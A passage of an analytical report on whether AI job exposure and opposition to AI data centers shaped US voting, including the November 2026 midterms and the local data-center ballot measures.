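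The effect looks too large to come from AI hiring alone. One standard deviation is roughly one more AI posting per 1,000 vacancies, so in a county with 5,000 vacancies and 50,000 voters, five more AI postings would be associated with 1,700 more Democratic votes. The measure probably also reflects other changes in places that were already growing or attracting graduates. The usual protection against this problem is weak here because the formula uses changes in each county's own postings instead of national changes.

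A forecaster also can't use this study to predict the reaction to job losses, because AI hiring measures new demand for workers. If voters reward the president's party for new jobs, those who lose work would punish it, whichever party it is. In 2024 the president was a Democrat, so voters who rewarded the president's party and voters who moved left both voted Democratic. By November 2026 the president was a Republican, and local AI hiring could have helped Republicans by improving the economy and Democrats by attracting graduates.

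### Could exposed suburbs swing elections?

Interviewed in *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt* (Angelo, 2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti of Digital Planet describes a "Wired Belt" of office workers around big cities, including the suburbs of Philadelphia, Atlanta, Phoenix and Detroit. He expects these workers to be more forceful than displaced factory workers were, because they write well, know how to organize and can reach their member of Congress. Very few votes can decide a presidential election, and in 2024 Donald Trump won Wisconsin by only about 29,000.

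About one-sixth of the jobs that Digital Planet counts as vulnerable are in swing states. That is roughly the share one would expect if the risk were spread evenly, since the seven states usually counted as swing states in 2024 have 93 of the 538 electoral votes, or 17%. Muro and colleagues rank Arizona and Georgia among the 15 most exposed states, Nevada last, and the other four in between. Digital Planet's index gives only one figure for each metropolitan area, so it can't show whether Bucks County, a contested suburb, is more exposed than the city of Philadelphia.

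The argument depends on how many affected people vote and how many of them switch parties:

change in margin = people affected × turnout × net share who switch × 2

The last term is 2 because a switched vote takes one vote from one party and gives one to the other. Suppose a state has 3 million jobs, a margin of 29,000 votes and a turnout of 65%. The table shows how many affected voters would have to switch, after subtracting those who switch the other way.

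| Group that reacts | Share of workers | Number of workers | Net share who must switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose a job, at the limit of current evidence | 2% | 60,000 | 37% |
| Lose a job, in Digital Planet's central forecast | 6% | 180,000 | 12% |
| Think their job is likely to go within five years | 12% | 360,000 | 6% |
| Work in the most exposed quarter of jobs | 25% | 750,000 | 3% |

The 12% is the overall share in the Gallup survey. A small shift in votes among everyone in an exposed job could decide a close state, but if only people who lost their jobs reacted, an improbably large share of them would have to switch, given the losses that current data allow. Chakravorti partly recognizes this, arguing that the threat alone should be enough if people "start connecting the dots". That argument is about perceived threat, so exposure maps are only indirect evidence for it.

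It also assumes that displaced workers keep voting. If turnout among the 180,000 in the second row fell to 50%, the share who would have to switch would rise from 12% to 16%. Lower turnout could also hurt the party these workers already support. If 27,000 of them who would have voted 60% to 40% for Democrats stayed home, the Democrats' margin would fall by 5,400 votes. Chakravorti notes that many Wired Belt voters lean Democratic, though they moved to the right in 2024.

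A political reaction also depends on workers blaming AI. If an employer lays off 40 people and cites AI, they may blame it, but a graduate who gets no replies to applications can't tell whether AI, interest rates or other applicants are responsible. The most exposed suburban professionals may also have less to be angry about, because they are better placed to recover from a layoff than the clerical workers whom Manning and colleagues consider most vulnerable.

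Finally, a party has to offer these voters something. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) cites a March NBC News poll in which 20% of Americans said Republicans would do better at governing AI, 19% said Democrats would, and about six in ten chose neither party. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). The average Democrat and the average Republican had similar ratings on jobs and the economy, so a worried worker had little reason to prefer one party over the other.

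A party could still fill this gap. Bove reports a May survey by the University of Pennsylvania in which 65% of Americans said the government does too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans and 73% of independents. But regulation can mean child safety rules or tests of new models, so the survey doesn't show that they would vote for a program to help displaced office workers.

### The November 2026 midterms

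Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. No published analysis appears to have compared the results with local exposure to AI, so claims that exposed suburbs caused the swing have not been tested directly.

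Polls suggest that AI had little influence on how people voted. About four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Brent Buchanan, whose polling firm Cygnal works for Republicans, found that only 1% said AI had driven their vote, the lowest of any option. But voters did put AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The 1% may also understate AI's influence, since voters worried about losing an office job or about a data center raising their electricity bills could well have answered "the economy".

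The swing also extended beyond professional suburbs. Noah (2026), in *Developing! The Democrats Are (Almost) the Working-Class Party Again*, reports important Democratic gains among working-class voters. These gains could still reflect a reaction to AI, because call center and office support workers may count as working class, but they fit poorly with an explanation that relies mainly on well-paid professionals.

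Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were AI boosters. This doesn't show that their views on AI lost them votes. If most Republicans in competitive seats were boosters, most of the losers would be boosters in any election that went badly for the party. A better test would compare boosters with skeptics of the same party in districts with similar past results.

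A researcher could use county election results to test whether exposure helps explain how people vote. The outcome would be the change in the Democratic vote since an earlier election, and the explanatory variables would include exposure by place of residence, recent changes in local employment of young office workers, and the share of graduates. The researcher should also check whether exposed counties were already moving toward Democrats before ChatGPT was released. Including exposure and job losses separately would show whether voters responded to changes in local jobs or whether the exposure score was just a proxy for education. Measuring perceived threat would require a survey, because neither exposure nor job losses capture it.

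### Votes against data centers

Data centers, the buildings that house the computers behind AI, caused a much clearer reaction. In November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about them, and Mills reports that the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for data centers and other developments.

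*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) puts the total vote against development at 77% and describes anger over utility bills, water use and air pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concerns about land use and local control. In Texas, the complaint was partly about taxes. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an organizer who said rural counties resented tax breaks worth billions for data centers while officials were closing schools for lack of money.

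A map of AI exposure would have been a poor guide to these votes. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in Urbana, Upper Sandusky, Piqua and other small communities. These towns don't seem to have their own exposure scores, but places like them usually score below the big office centers. Even a machine operator whose job AI can't do may worry about electricity bills. A forecaster could better predict where opposition will arise by mapping proposed sites, electricity prices, water shortages and tax breaks.

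The result doesn't show how people would vote in towns without a measure, because measures appear where a project or an organized opposition already exists. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives. But in a May Gallup survey cited by Newsweek, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data center in their own community.

Opposition to data centers also meets two of the conditions that are doubtful for exposed suburbs. Residents know which company wants to build and where, so they have someone to blame, and candidates offered them a choice. On Newsweek's scale, congressional Republicans average 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. Data centers were the only one of the five subjects on which party predicted a member's position. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took the governorships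 of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. In Ohio's Senate race, voters who opposed a data center in their community favored the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, in the exit poll that CBS News (2026) reported, but the poll can't show how many would have voted for him anyway.

The parties' supporters differed less on the ballot measures than their politicians did. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas had voted in much the same way.

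Fear of losing work may have contributed to the data center votes. Persily argued that general anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, and people in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" places where nobody works. A survey could separate fear of AI from concern about electricity and water by asking voters about an AI data center and about a factory that would use as much of both. If voters opposed the two equally, fear of AI would have added little to the opposition.

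### Do forecasts add to the fear?

People are much more worried about jobs in general than about their own. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* cites polls in which 63% of Americans expected AI to reduce overall employment, about five times the share of workers in the Gallup survey who thought they would probably lose their own job. Job losses to AI so far are too small for most people with the general fear to have got it from losing work themselves, so much of it must have come from other people, the news or public predictions.

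Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has warned that half of the office jobs now open to beginners could disappear because of AI, and GZERO Media observes that such predictions affect politics whether or not they are accurate. Persily thought that executives' warnings had increased public anxiety. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, met young union members in Michigan who feared spending years and borrowing money to learn a trade that AI would then eliminate. If enough young people avoid an occupation for this reason, employment in it could fall partly because of the forecast.

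These observations come from people close to the campaigns and don't establish how much of the fear comes from forecasts. Some evidence points the other way. Antoniades and colleagues note that Andrew Yang's 2020 presidential campaign, which centered on jobs lost to technology, failed to gain broad support. They also cite research by Raviv, who found that public figures rarely linked AI to unemployment after ChatGPT's release. But that research predates the warnings of 2025 and 2026, so it is weak evidence about their effect.

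Researchers could use published rankings to test whether a forecast itself makes people more worried. Digital Planet named 25 cities at highest risk. The cities ranked 24th and 27th probably have almost the same projected losses, but local news is more likely to cover the one on the list. If residents of cities just inside the list became more worried than residents of cities just outside it, the list probably caused the difference. One ranking has too few cities near the cutoff for a reliable answer, but researchers could combine several. They could also show randomly chosen survey respondents their own area's rank, with or without its margin of error, and ask about job fears and voting plans several weeks later.

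Until someone runs such a test, forecasters interpreting votes should allow for the possibility that a widely reported map changed how people in exposed places voted by making them anxious, even where AI had taken few jobs. An analyst who later finds a link between exposure and votes could mistake the effect of the publicity for the effect of job losses. Forecasters can reduce the risk of needless alarm by stating next to each local score that it measures what AI could do, and by reporting how many jobs are known to have been lost so far, even if the number is zero, or saying that it is unknown.
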